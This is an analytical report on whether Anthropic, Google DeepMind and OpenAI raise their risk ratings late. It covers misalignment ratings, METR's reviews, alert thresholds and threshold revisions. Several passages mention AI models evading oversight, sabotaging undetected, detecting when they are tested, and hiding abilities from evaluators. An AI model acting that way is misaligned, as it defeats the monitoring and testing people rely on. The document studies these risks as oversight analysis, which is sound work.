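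The difference between the two probabilities matters because it can change whether a developer should escalate. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the escalation formula sets the escalation point at about 0.2%, so the developer should escalate at 1% but not at 0.1%. When the danger is as large as the one Anthropic describes, most of the important decisions may depend on differences between probabilities that people ordinarily describe in the same words.

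Readers would learn more from even a wide range, such as 0.1% to 2%, than from "low" or "very low". Anthropic could fairly object that nobody knows how to calculate these probabilities and that a precise figure would be misleading, but its staff must have had some reason to prefer "low" to "very low".

### METR agreed, but not because of the safeguards

METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic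 had withheld from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the method would often produce the same finding when the risk was high. Suppose an observer initially puts the chance of a high risk at 20%. Suppose also that Anthropic's method would produce a rating of "low" 95% of the time if the risk were low, and 70% of the time if it were high. After seeing that rating, the observer should put the chance of a high risk at (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95), or about 16%, which is only about four percentage points lower than before.

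METR's reason for agreeing also depends on the limits of current models. Developers are trying to make models more capable, so this argument will weaken with each release unless better safeguards make up for it. Readers therefore shouldn't assume that the present rating will apply to Anthropic's next model, though this doesn't mean the rating is too low now.

Jurkovic and colleagues described METR's review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators. Anthropic again had a veto but removed nothing, and its feedback didn't change METR's conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarized METR as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low.

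### Two increases in a row

The martingale test can't really be applied to Anthropic's ratings. They have risen twice and never fallen, but if increases and decreases were equally likely, two changes would both be increases a quarter of the time. A rating that starts at "very low" also has almost no room to fall.

Using numbers instead of words would help less than one might expect. Suppose "very low" had meant 0.5% and "low" meant 3%. Even if the claim stayed the same, a forecaster who made no mistakes could raise the estimate sixfold up to one time in six. Augenblick and Rabin's test would need about 300 claims that started at 1%, and many of them would stay unresolved because successful sabotage might never be discovered.

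The ratings also concern different models, and Anthropic changed its definition of the harm between ratings. Having more companies answer the same question over the same period would allow a better comparison. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* began this with a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but one round can't show a trend.

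Anthropic's change of rating in August counts in its favour. Its policy didn't require it to replace "very low" with "low", and it could have defended the old rating with its own evidence. It chose the less flattering rating and explained why, two months before METR published its review. The first report in the series was also voluntary, and a company determined to look safe would be unlikely to start rating this risk before it had to.

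Anthropic deserves only qualified credit for raising its rating to "low". It had just disclosed three break-ins, and a government body had published a fourth case, so repeating "very low" would have been awkward. The new rating also committed Anthropic to little, because its policy attaches its main duties to capability thresholds rather than to these ratings. Nor was the company always as candid. Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer, complained that it had told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic later walked this back and that Amodei agreed it could have handled the matter better.

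Anthropic could show whether its rating came late or the risk grew by stating what it now thinks the risk from Opus 4.6 was in February. The model and the date would be the same, so any change in the rating would come from what the company has learned since. Anthropic has already revised its February rating for known weapons in this way, and the January break-in is an obvious reason to do the same for misalignment.

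## Google DeepMind's early-warning alerts

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), so its record may show whether an intermediate step helps a developer raise its risk levels on time. From Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 to Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026, at least five of its models reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and at least two reached the one for weapons. Google did not declare that any of these models had reached the corresponding CCL.

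### What an alert requires

When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the framework, it promised to test its models often enough to get warning before one reached a critical capability level (CCL). It places the alert where a model might reach the CCL before the next round of tests, so the right placement depends on how fast models improve and how often Google tests them. If models gain 10 points a month on some scale and Google tests every three months, an alert 30 points below the CCL is just early enough. If models start improving twice as fast, Google must either lower the alert by another 30 points or test every six weeks, and the framework allows both.

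Google DeepMind's current framework requires a response plan after an alert, but it sets no deadline for the plan and doesn't require the company to publish it. Most plans centre on safeguards, but Google has more freedom if the model is still far from the CCL. Under *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), the plan for such a model could consist of extra tests to show when it needed stronger safeguards. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Google replaced that option with the option to move the alert threshold.

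### What the tracked levels added

An alert is a forecast that a model may soon reach a CCL, while a Tracked Capability Level is a finding about what the model can do now. Version 3.1 added this lower tier for significant rather than severe harm. Before releasing a model at a tracked level, Google must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and judge it acceptable, but it needn't write the safety case that a CCL requires.

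Google has two tracked levels, one for weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the weapons level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks on this smaller scale. The second level concerns a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to work out the details of its own deployment. For a model at this level, Google must periodically assess the risk of misalignment, including from sensitive internal uses such as automating AI research.

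The stealth level has almost the same wording as an earlier critical level, which was exploratory and had no rules about when the risk was acceptable. Google ranked the stealth level lower but gave it more practical force.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary by Frontier Risk, describes the new version as tracking some risks earlier. Cyberattacks aren't among them, although Google's models had been at the alert level for cyberattacks longer than for any other risk.

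### The findings for each danger

| Danger | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Alert reached, CCL undecided | Alert not reached | Alert reached, CCL not reached |
| Cyberattacks | Alert reached, CCL not reached | Alert reached, CCL not reached | Alert reached, CCL not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | Not yet in the framework | Alert not reached | Alert not reached |
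| AI research | CCL not reached | Alert not reached | Alert not reached |
| Stealth and situational awareness | CCL not reached | CCL not reached | Tracked level not reached |

Google had fairly direct evidence on manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in which conversations with Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than flashcards did on most measures. The model used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but wasn't significantly more effective.

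To test Gemini 3 Pro's ability to do AI research, Google gave it five engineering tasks from a public benchmark. Its total score was well below the alert threshold. Google then inferred that a model unable to automate research couldn't yet speed it up substantially. METR objected when Anthropic similarly neglected the possibility that AI could accelerate research without fully automating it. By October 2026 Google was assessing acceleration separately. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of the work.

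Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro each solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven situational awareness challenges. Gemini 3.7 Flash could detect when it was being tested but couldn't get around the restrictions.

### Cyberattacks: eleven of twelve, then none of thirteen

Google's cyber alert relied mainly on challenges that each test one difficult part of an attack, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Twelve are at the level of an experienced professional. Google gives a model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counts the challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds.

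The Gemini 2.5 models solved at most 6 of the 12. Deep Think solved only 4, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), and Google still judged that it had reached the alert. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, two of them through unintended shortcuts. Google counted those two because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly. Google didn't give the score that triggers the alert, so outsiders can't calculate how far any of these models exceeded it.

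A model that solves 11 of 12 challenges has almost saturated the test. Google had expected this and worked with an outside company on 13 harder challenges, which simulate whole multi-stage attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google said these preliminary results confirmed that the model was below the CCL.

Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 challenges, so it was probably failing badly at one or more stages, unless Google gave it fewer attempts than usual. A model that got through each of four stages half the time would complete an average of one attempt in 16. With ten attempts at each challenge, it would almost certainly complete at least one.

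But the new challenges test whether a model can carry out an attack alone, while the CCL concerns how much it helps human attackers. Google had studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and asked experts what each stage had cost, to estimate how much AI might save an attacker. A model that writes a difficult exploit and leaves the rest to a person could save the attacker a great deal and still fail all 13 challenges. The older challenges measure that kind of help more directly, and Gemini 3 Pro had solved nearly all the hard ones. Google did not publish its estimate of the savings or say how large they would have to be for a model to reach the CCL.

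Google therefore raised the alert on one kind of evidence and used another to conclude that the model had not reached the CCL. That can be sound, since an alert is supposed to prompt a harder test. The conclusion would be more convincing if Google had said beforehand how many of the 13 challenges a model must solve to reach the CCL. Instead, its cybersecurity experts review the results and decide.

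The finding was the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 (ConductAtlas, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*) and for Gemini 3.7 Flash in August.

### Weapons: an alert that lapsed and returned

Deep Think was the first Gemini model to reach the weapons alert. It scored higher than earlier models on every multiple-choice test of biology and chemistry that Google reported, and it often gave more detailed answers to open questions. Google concluded that the model had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to reach the alert, but said it needed further study to decide whether the model had also reached the CCL. Google released the model anyway, with extra safeguards supported by an internal safety case.

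In November Google said that it initially couldn't rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL, but that later analysis confirmed the model was below it. Google didn't describe that analysis, so readers can see almost none of the evidence for clearing the model, though they can see some of the evidence that raised the alert.

Gemini 3 Pro then fell below the alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on a test of planning DNA cloning and did not differ significantly from it on a test of solving virology laboratory problems. Google had revised its framework between the two models, and said the new version was better calibrated to real-world harm. Previously, a model reached the CCL if it substantially increased a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. Under the revision, it reaches the CCL if its help would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale.

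Outside testers also found evidence that Gemini 3 Pro posed little danger. On chemical and biological tasks, it saved trained people time but gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes made them do worse. This supports Google's finding about the model, but the alert's disappearance doesn't show that risk fell, because Google had changed what it was measuring.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model card for a smaller, cheaper model, reports the alert again, this time with reasons. The model reached the alert because some expert red-teamers had obtained accurate, usable information from it for every stage of both scenarios they tested. But the average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details, so Google ruled out "with reasonable confidence" that the model had reached the CCL.

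Google used the same exercise to raise the alert and to conclude that the model had not reached the higher level. An average can hide the most dangerous results. If two of ten red-teamers score 10 out of 10 and the other eight score 2, the average is only 3.6, even though two people got everything they wanted. Google's point about steering is stronger, because the CCL concerns people with limited resources, who may not know what to ask. It would be weaker if an expert could write down the successful questions for others to copy.

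Google also ruled out the lower, tracked level for Gemini 3.7 Flash, saying that the model lacked the depth needed to complete Google's "priority harm journeys". This is odd given the finding that some experts got usable information for the full journey in both scenarios. Google describes alerts as only "marginally earlier" than CCLs, so a model that reaches an alert should already have passed the tracked level. Google may have used different scenarios for the two levels, or set the alert further below the CCL than "marginally" suggests. Either way, the tracked level gave no earlier warning for this model than the alert did.

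### From two months to two hours

An alert is of little use to outsiders if they learn of it long after a model's release. In April 2025, Google promised in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". When Google updated the card on 9 May, it dropped that promise from the introduction and kept only the plan for a technical report after general release. That report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, 62 days after the first card. It is fair to criticise Google for the delay, because the model was already in preview.

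Later documents came faster. Google published Deep Think's card for its launch in August, but the weapons question was still open. According to the dates in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, Gemini 3 Pro's card followed on 18 November, and Google published the full framework report that same month. In that report, Google also answered the weapons question about Deep Think, three to four months after releasing that model.

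Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026 in Kavukcuoglu's (2026) post *Gemini 4 Argon*. Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that cybersecurity defenders would get access first. Kavukcuoglu announced the general release on 13 October. Two hours later, Dragan and Popa (2026) published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google's account of its approach to the model's safety and security.

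### Head start or resting place?

The framework allows a line of models to stay between the alert and the CCL indefinitely, because Google doesn't have to escalate after a certain number of alerts or months. A model leaves this position if Google finds that it has reached the CCL or can no longer rule that out. Google said in November 2025 that in the second case it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly. A later model can also drop below the alert without being less capable if Google moves the alert or redefines the CCL.

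In its defence, Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before models reach a CCL, as it did with Deep Think. Google restricted the model's dangerous answers, monitored use, acted against abusive accounts and tested the safeguards against jailbreaks. Its security already met the standard it recommended at the time for the weapons CCL. It also kept weapons safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro after the alert had lapsed. Anthropic took a similar precaution with Opus 4. If the safeguards are as strong as a declaration would require, declaring late does little direct harm.

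A sceptic could reply that an alert stops giving warning once every new model sets it off. After Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, the older cyber test could hardly show whether the next model was closer to the CCL. Staying at the alert is also less burdensome for Google than declaring a CCL, which would require a safety case. That difference grew in April 2026, when Google raised the security it recommends at the CCLs for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The alert reduces the incentive to delay declaring a CCL only if Google's safeguards get stronger as its models approach it. Gemini 3.7 Flash shipped with updated safeguards against weapons and cyber misuse, but Google hasn't tied specific improvements to how close a model is to the CCL.

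A year of cyber alerts without a declaration isn't suspicious in itself. If each alert meant a 20% chance that the next of these five models would reach the CCL, there would be a 41% chance that none of the four models after Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it. If each alert meant a 50% chance, that probability would be about 6%. Google hasn't said what probability an alert represents.

The alerts don't show which of the two accounts is right, because a careful company with a wide safety margin and a reluctant one could both have reported the same findings. Scores on the 13 harder challenges could help if Google published them for each new model. If successive models solved two, then five, then nine, Google would need a good explanation for leaving the finding unchanged. Scores that stayed near zero would support Google's account, at least for attacks that a model carries out alone.

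## Thresholds rewritten as models approach them

A developer can also keep a model below a threshold by changing the threshold. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised theirs too. Some revisions came within days or weeks of a model that might have crossed the old threshold. Others corrected mistakes, and one of these corrections later required Anthropic to escalate early.

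Most of the Anthropic dates below come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Date | Change | Model near the line | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0: self-replication no longer requires ASL-3, but Anthropic must show that models are far below its thresholds | None known | Mixed |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1: drops the promise to define each level's successor in advance, adds a weapons threshold | Opus 4, 52 days before release | Mixed |
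| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI: may adjust its safeguards if a rival is careless | ChatGPT Agent, rated High in biology that July | Loosened |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2: ASL-3 security need not stop skilled insiders | Opus 4, 8 days before release | Loosened |
| By November 2025 | Google: redefines its weapons CCL | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Unclear |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0: drops the commitment to pause and the lower research threshold, adds Risk Reports | Opus 4.6 | Loosened, with more disclosure |
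| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1: redefines research automation | Mythos Preview | Mostly clarified |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3: redefines novel weapons | Mythos Preview | Mixed |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4: redefines research automation again | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Loosened |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI: announces a rewrite | Astra | No new text yet |

### Two edits before Opus 4

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would know its next stopping point before getting close to it. It withdrew the promise in March 2025, when it expected its models to approach the ASL-3 threshold soon. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

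Anthropic kept part of the original promise by describing the next thresholds for weapons and for research automation in the same revision. But it never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards, according to Williams and Freund, and it removed all mention of them in version 3.0. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls the March changes "minor updates" and mentions the new promise but not the one it replaced. Readers had to open the policy's changelog to learn that an earlier promise had been replaced.

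The edit of 14 May kept the threshold but weakened the security required once a model crossed it. Until then, the only insiders Anthropic had explicitly excluded from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded all insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic argued that the danger from known weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than a theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights would add little to that danger.

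That argument is plausible, but Anthropic could have made it months earlier. Eight days before launch, it presumably knew how well its security worked. A skilled employee with access is much harder to stop than an outsider, so the old standard might well have delayed Opus 4.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

Williams and Freund point out that before February 2026, Anthropic presented its policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) changed the strictest safeguards, including security strong enough to keep state-backed thieves from taking a model's weights, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It remained committed to the ASL-3 protections already in place.

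The research thresholds changed too. Under the old policy, a model reached the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Version 3.0 kept only the criterion that had been Anthropic's working definition of the higher threshold, AI R&D-5, which was whether a model could make AI advance as far in one year as it had in two years at the pace of 2018 to 2024. A model that could replace junior researchers but not double the pace of progress would therefore no longer cross a threshold. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic had written that confidently ruling out AI R&D-4 was "becoming increasingly difficult".

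Williams and Freund also noticed that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear weapons and references to cyber operations from the policy without explanation. The old policy had no cyber threshold, only a note that Anthropic was assessing the danger, so removing the cyber references didn't keep any model from a higher level. But six weeks later the company was warning about Mythos Preview's hacking skill.

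### Research automation, redefined twice

Readers of version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy pointed out that doubling the rate of progress could mean either that AI capabilities as a whole improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adopts the first meaning. If capabilities normally grew ninefold in a year, measured as the equivalent increase in computing power, doubling the rate would fit two years' growth into one, an 81-fold increase.

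Five days later, Anthropic published its system card for Mythos Preview, with the estimates of a fourfold gain in staff productivity and an overall speed-up below twofold. Those figures put the model above the threshold if version 3.0 was read as measuring productivity, but below it if read as measuring AI progress. Anthropic chose the second reading, which fits the original wording better because it referred to AI progress. Version 3.1 also added that a model crosses the threshold if it can replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic called the updates minor on its website but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold in the policy's changelog.

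Version 3.1 compared the pace of progress with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also requires the pace to be double the fastest that Anthropic had seen, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed significantly. Suppose that fastest pace was 100, and that progress would now have slowed to 60 without AI because the easy ideas have run out, but runs at 120 with AI. That is double the pace without AI, which is enough for the version 3.1 comparison, but version 3.4 would require a pace of 200.

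Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the overall trend may continue. This reasoning is coherent, but the slowdown might end. If the pace without AI recovered to 100 and AI still doubled it, progress would jump to 200 even though the models had not improved, and the warning would come late.

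Anthropic also uses this threshold to define a "highly capable" model. Other duties depend on that definition, including the company's promises to delay development in certain circumstances and the requirement for outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report. Making the threshold harder to reach postpones those duties as well.

### Novel weapons

Until May 2026, the threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help threat actors" cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Such actors included moderately resourced teams with expert support. The current version covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such weapons require. A model meets this threshold only if a well-resourced team could use it to do the whole job without one of the perhaps few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need to recruit.

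Anthropic raised the required ability but lowered the required harm to consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". It also made the text more specific by giving the example of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and by measuring the model's contribution against the AI available in 2023.

Anthropic had conceded in April that, read literally, the threshold's old wording about significant help already applied to Mythos Preview and many other models, so it is fair to suspect that the revision let it avoid declaring the threshold crossed. But that declaration would have required little of Anthropic, because its plan for this threshold mostly extends the protections it already had for known weapons.

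### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework introduced a clause that allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The clause affects the safeguards that a rating requires, not the rating itself.

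Anthropic's second policy had a similar clause, but version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Williams and Freund explain that the company used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if others fell short, but now starts from weaker ones and adds to them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic now also promises that if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed their efforts, and will delay its own work until it can do so.

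A single secretive competitor could prevent that condition from being met. Companies usually don't know what their rivals are doing, and the two clauses then have very different effects. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards because it can't confirm that any rival has been careless, while Anthropic only has to follow its own plan because it can't confirm that all its rivals have been careful.

### The defence of revising

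When developers set the first thresholds, they had to guess which abilities would matter and how to measure them. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have required ASL-3 safeguards. By October 2024 the company had decided that this ability, at the level it first had in mind, didn't justify those safeguards and should lead to more testing instead. It also dropped a rule that its tests leave a sixfold margin of computing power below each threshold, because it couldn't predict such margins with confidence. It moved full assessments from every three months to every six because the shorter interval had left too little time to do them well.

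In the same revision, Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a requirement to show that each model was far enough below the thresholds. Seven months later, Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 because of that requirement, so the field's best-known early escalation came from a revised rule.

Some of the safeguards that Anthropic had promised may also be impossible for any single company to provide. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, says the highest grade of security, meant to withstand the most capable states, isn't currently possible. A company that insisted on it would have to stop development for a long time, and Anthropic expects that less careful developers would carry on. Anthropic admitted in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

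Karnofsky argues more broadly, as Mowshowitz summarises him in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that a company can't know enough in advance to choose its commitments well and may bind itself to something harmful. Anthropic would also struggle to explain a pause while a model was in the zone of ambiguity, because it couldn't show the danger to anyone else, and rivals might treat the pause as an opportunity.

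Easier terms may also lead to more honest ratings, since the old rules gave Anthropic a strong reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold. Its publications since then partly fit that claim. In August it raised its misalignment rating and disclosed embarrassing failures, but it still hasn't declared that a model has crossed either of the two higher thresholds, for novel weapons and research automation.

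### The objection

Mowshowitz accepts that pausing only because of an old promise might be foolish, and he credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the promise. But he objects that people had relied on that promise. The only penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment is that people get angry, and he thinks Karnofsky treats that anger as one more reason not to make commitments. If a company can withdraw a commitment once it becomes hard to keep, outsiders should treat it as a statement of intent.

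Anthropic's staff appear to have encouraged the stronger interpretation. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger called the conditions "very clear" and quoted the sentence "we commit to pause the scaling". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held accountable for making the promise.

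Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, adds that commitments are most useful when circumstances are unfavourable. He believes Anthropic and its staff used theirs to dismiss critics, recruit people who worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly agreed, saying that much of what the company and its staff said in 2023 and 2024 deserved criticism for making the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were.

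Chris Painter of METR worried that without thresholds that can halt development, risk could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. This resembles the problem of small, late steps, except that no step would be large enough to force a decision.

Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was mistaken if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost.

### GovAI's middle position

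Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later saw more good in it. They thought Anthropic could keep the commitment and pause, keep it and use the clause about rivals to avoid pausing, or drop it openly and offer something in return. They preferred the last option, partly because the clause creates a temptation to play down a model's own risk. They had also never thought a pause very likely.

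They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new disclosures. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own without giving up much, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability. They add that, by Anthropic's own reasoning, it should also campaign harder for regulation, because only rules that apply to every developer would solve the problem it describes.

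In their view, whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how others react. The August Risk Report and METR's two reviews suggest that the disclosures are substantive. Outsiders can learn more about the risk from them, but the disclosures don't oblige Anthropic to stop.

### A fair test for a revision

The timing of a revision proves little by itself, because developers release models and revise policies often. Suppose a company releases a major model every 60 days and revises its policy seven times on random dates. Each revision has a 13% chance of falling in the eight days before a release, so there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

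A better test is whether the developer already had the relevant results when it changed the text, and whether the old text would have required something that the new one doesn't. A developer that changes the text before it has results can't know which model will benefit. If it already has them, and the old text would have applied, it should have to show that the old text was wrong.

| Revision | Results already known? | Would the old text have applied? |
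|---|---|---|
| Promise to define ASL-4 | Partly | Yes, when Opus 4 came out under ASL-3 |
| Insiders, May 2025 | Probably | Yes, and it might have delayed Opus 4 |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals | Unclear | Not to ratings |
| Pause commitment | Some, but drafting began earlier | Not yet |
| AI R&D-4 | Yes, for Opus 4.6 | Not by Anthropic's own finding |
| Research automation, April 2026 | Probably | Only on the productivity reading |
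| Novel weapons | Yes | Yes, read literally |
| Research automation, July 2026 | Partly | Not by Anthropic's August estimate |
| OpenAI's rewrite | Yes, early ones | Yes, and OpenAI applied it |

Thomas says that staff were discussing something similar to version 3.0 as early as January 2025, more than a year before the results for Opus 4.6. So those results can't have prompted the idea, though they may have made it more urgent. It also means that Anthropic left a commitment in force for 13 months while some of its staff were considering a replacement. According to Mowshowitz, the board approved the change only shortly before publication.

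The two edits before Opus 4 look worst, because each removed a requirement that was about to apply. Both changed what Anthropic had to do at a given level, so neither shows that it avoided declaring that a model had reached one. The novel weapons revision is the clearest case of a threshold moving after a model had arguably reached it. Anthropic has a good argument that a threshold many ordinary models had already crossed couldn't have been measuring the intended danger, but it made that argument only after Mythos Preview had made the issue unavoidable.

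Even an honest developer would probably loosen its thresholds more often than it tightened them. The developer learns that a threshold is too low when a model crosses it and seems harmless, but may not learn that one is too high until a model below it does serious damage. Repeated loosening is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks, but it also means that the remaining thresholds are more likely to be too high than too low.

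OpenAI's rewrite shows that a developer can announce a revision and still apply the old text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported the first notice about Astra on 7 August. Eleven days later, according to Constantin, OpenAI said that its framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. Two weeks after announcing the rewrite, OpenAI found that Astra met the Critical threshold under the existing framework, without waiting for a new definition. When the new text appears, readers can check whether Astra would still be Critical under it.

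## Rules that would make escalation less predictably late

OpenAI rated Astra without waiting for its new framework, but it did so on its own judgment, and no rule required it. A better framework would leave less to judgment. Each cause of delay in the cases so far suggests a rule that would weaken it, though many of these rules would also produce more false alarms.

### What the present frameworks leave open

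*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, shows how much developers could improve their rules. In it, the research group SaferAI graded twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

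| Part of the policy | Best practices combined | Median developer |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Safeguards | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

The last row, which matters most for the timing of a rating, covers whether a developer states how much risk it will accept and which measurements would show that a model exceeds that limit. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining the limit. Without a stated limit, outsiders can't tell when a developer should have raised its rating, or whether it did so late.

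SaferAI scored what developers promised in writing, without judging how good the measures were or whether developers carried them out, so a developer could raise its score and still escalate late. Anthropic replaced much of its top-scoring policy two months after the study.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* makes the more basic criticism that a low test score shows only that testers didn't find an ability. The essay, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which doesn't endorse the individual pieces. They examined five frameworks, none later than March 2025, and inserted the words they thought were missing. Where Google DeepMind described safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm", they added "we assess to" before "pose". They found that no framework properly allowed for tests that miss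 an ability, and that none had a process for putting probabilities on risks.

How much a passed test should reassure a developer depends on how many dangerous models the test catches. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having crossed a threshold, and the developer's tests raise a false alarm for 10% of safe models. If the tests catch 90% of dangerous models, a model that passes still has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous. If they catch only half, because the model can hide its ability or the testers used poor tools, the chance is 12%. A developer that should escalate at 4.8% could release the model in the first case but not in the second, even though the model passed in both.

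Developers have since answered part of this complaint. Anthropic escalated with Opus 4, and OpenAI with GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, because they couldn't rule out the higher level. This approach allows for the possibility that tests miss something. Collman and colleagues also predict that honest figures would show continued development to be reckless, though a reader who doubts this could still want the figures.

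### Making the lower level the one that needs proof

Anthropic's threshold for automating research applies only if the company determines that a model has crossed it, so the lower level stays in place while the company is unsure. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up from AI was not yet twofold, but according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it expressed more doubt in the private version of its report. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

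METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had written that models it was already using might have crossed the threshold, but kept the finding that they had not. Its policy allowed this, but the decision to keep the finding is strong evidence of a predictable lag.

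A reversed default would work in three steps:

1. The higher level applies to every new model as soon as staff begin to use it.
2. The developer can return to the lower level by publishing a rule-out that gives the tests, the tools and the result that would have counted as a failure.
3. The rule-out expires after a fixed period, such as six months, or earlier if a new model or better tools raise the test scores by a set amount.

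Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 because its second policy contained part of this rule. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), an illustration for developers rather than METR's ideal, goes further on weapons. It presumes that a model has reached the dangerous tier if its biology scores resemble those of Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Only later evidence, such as a laboratory trial, can overturn that presumption.

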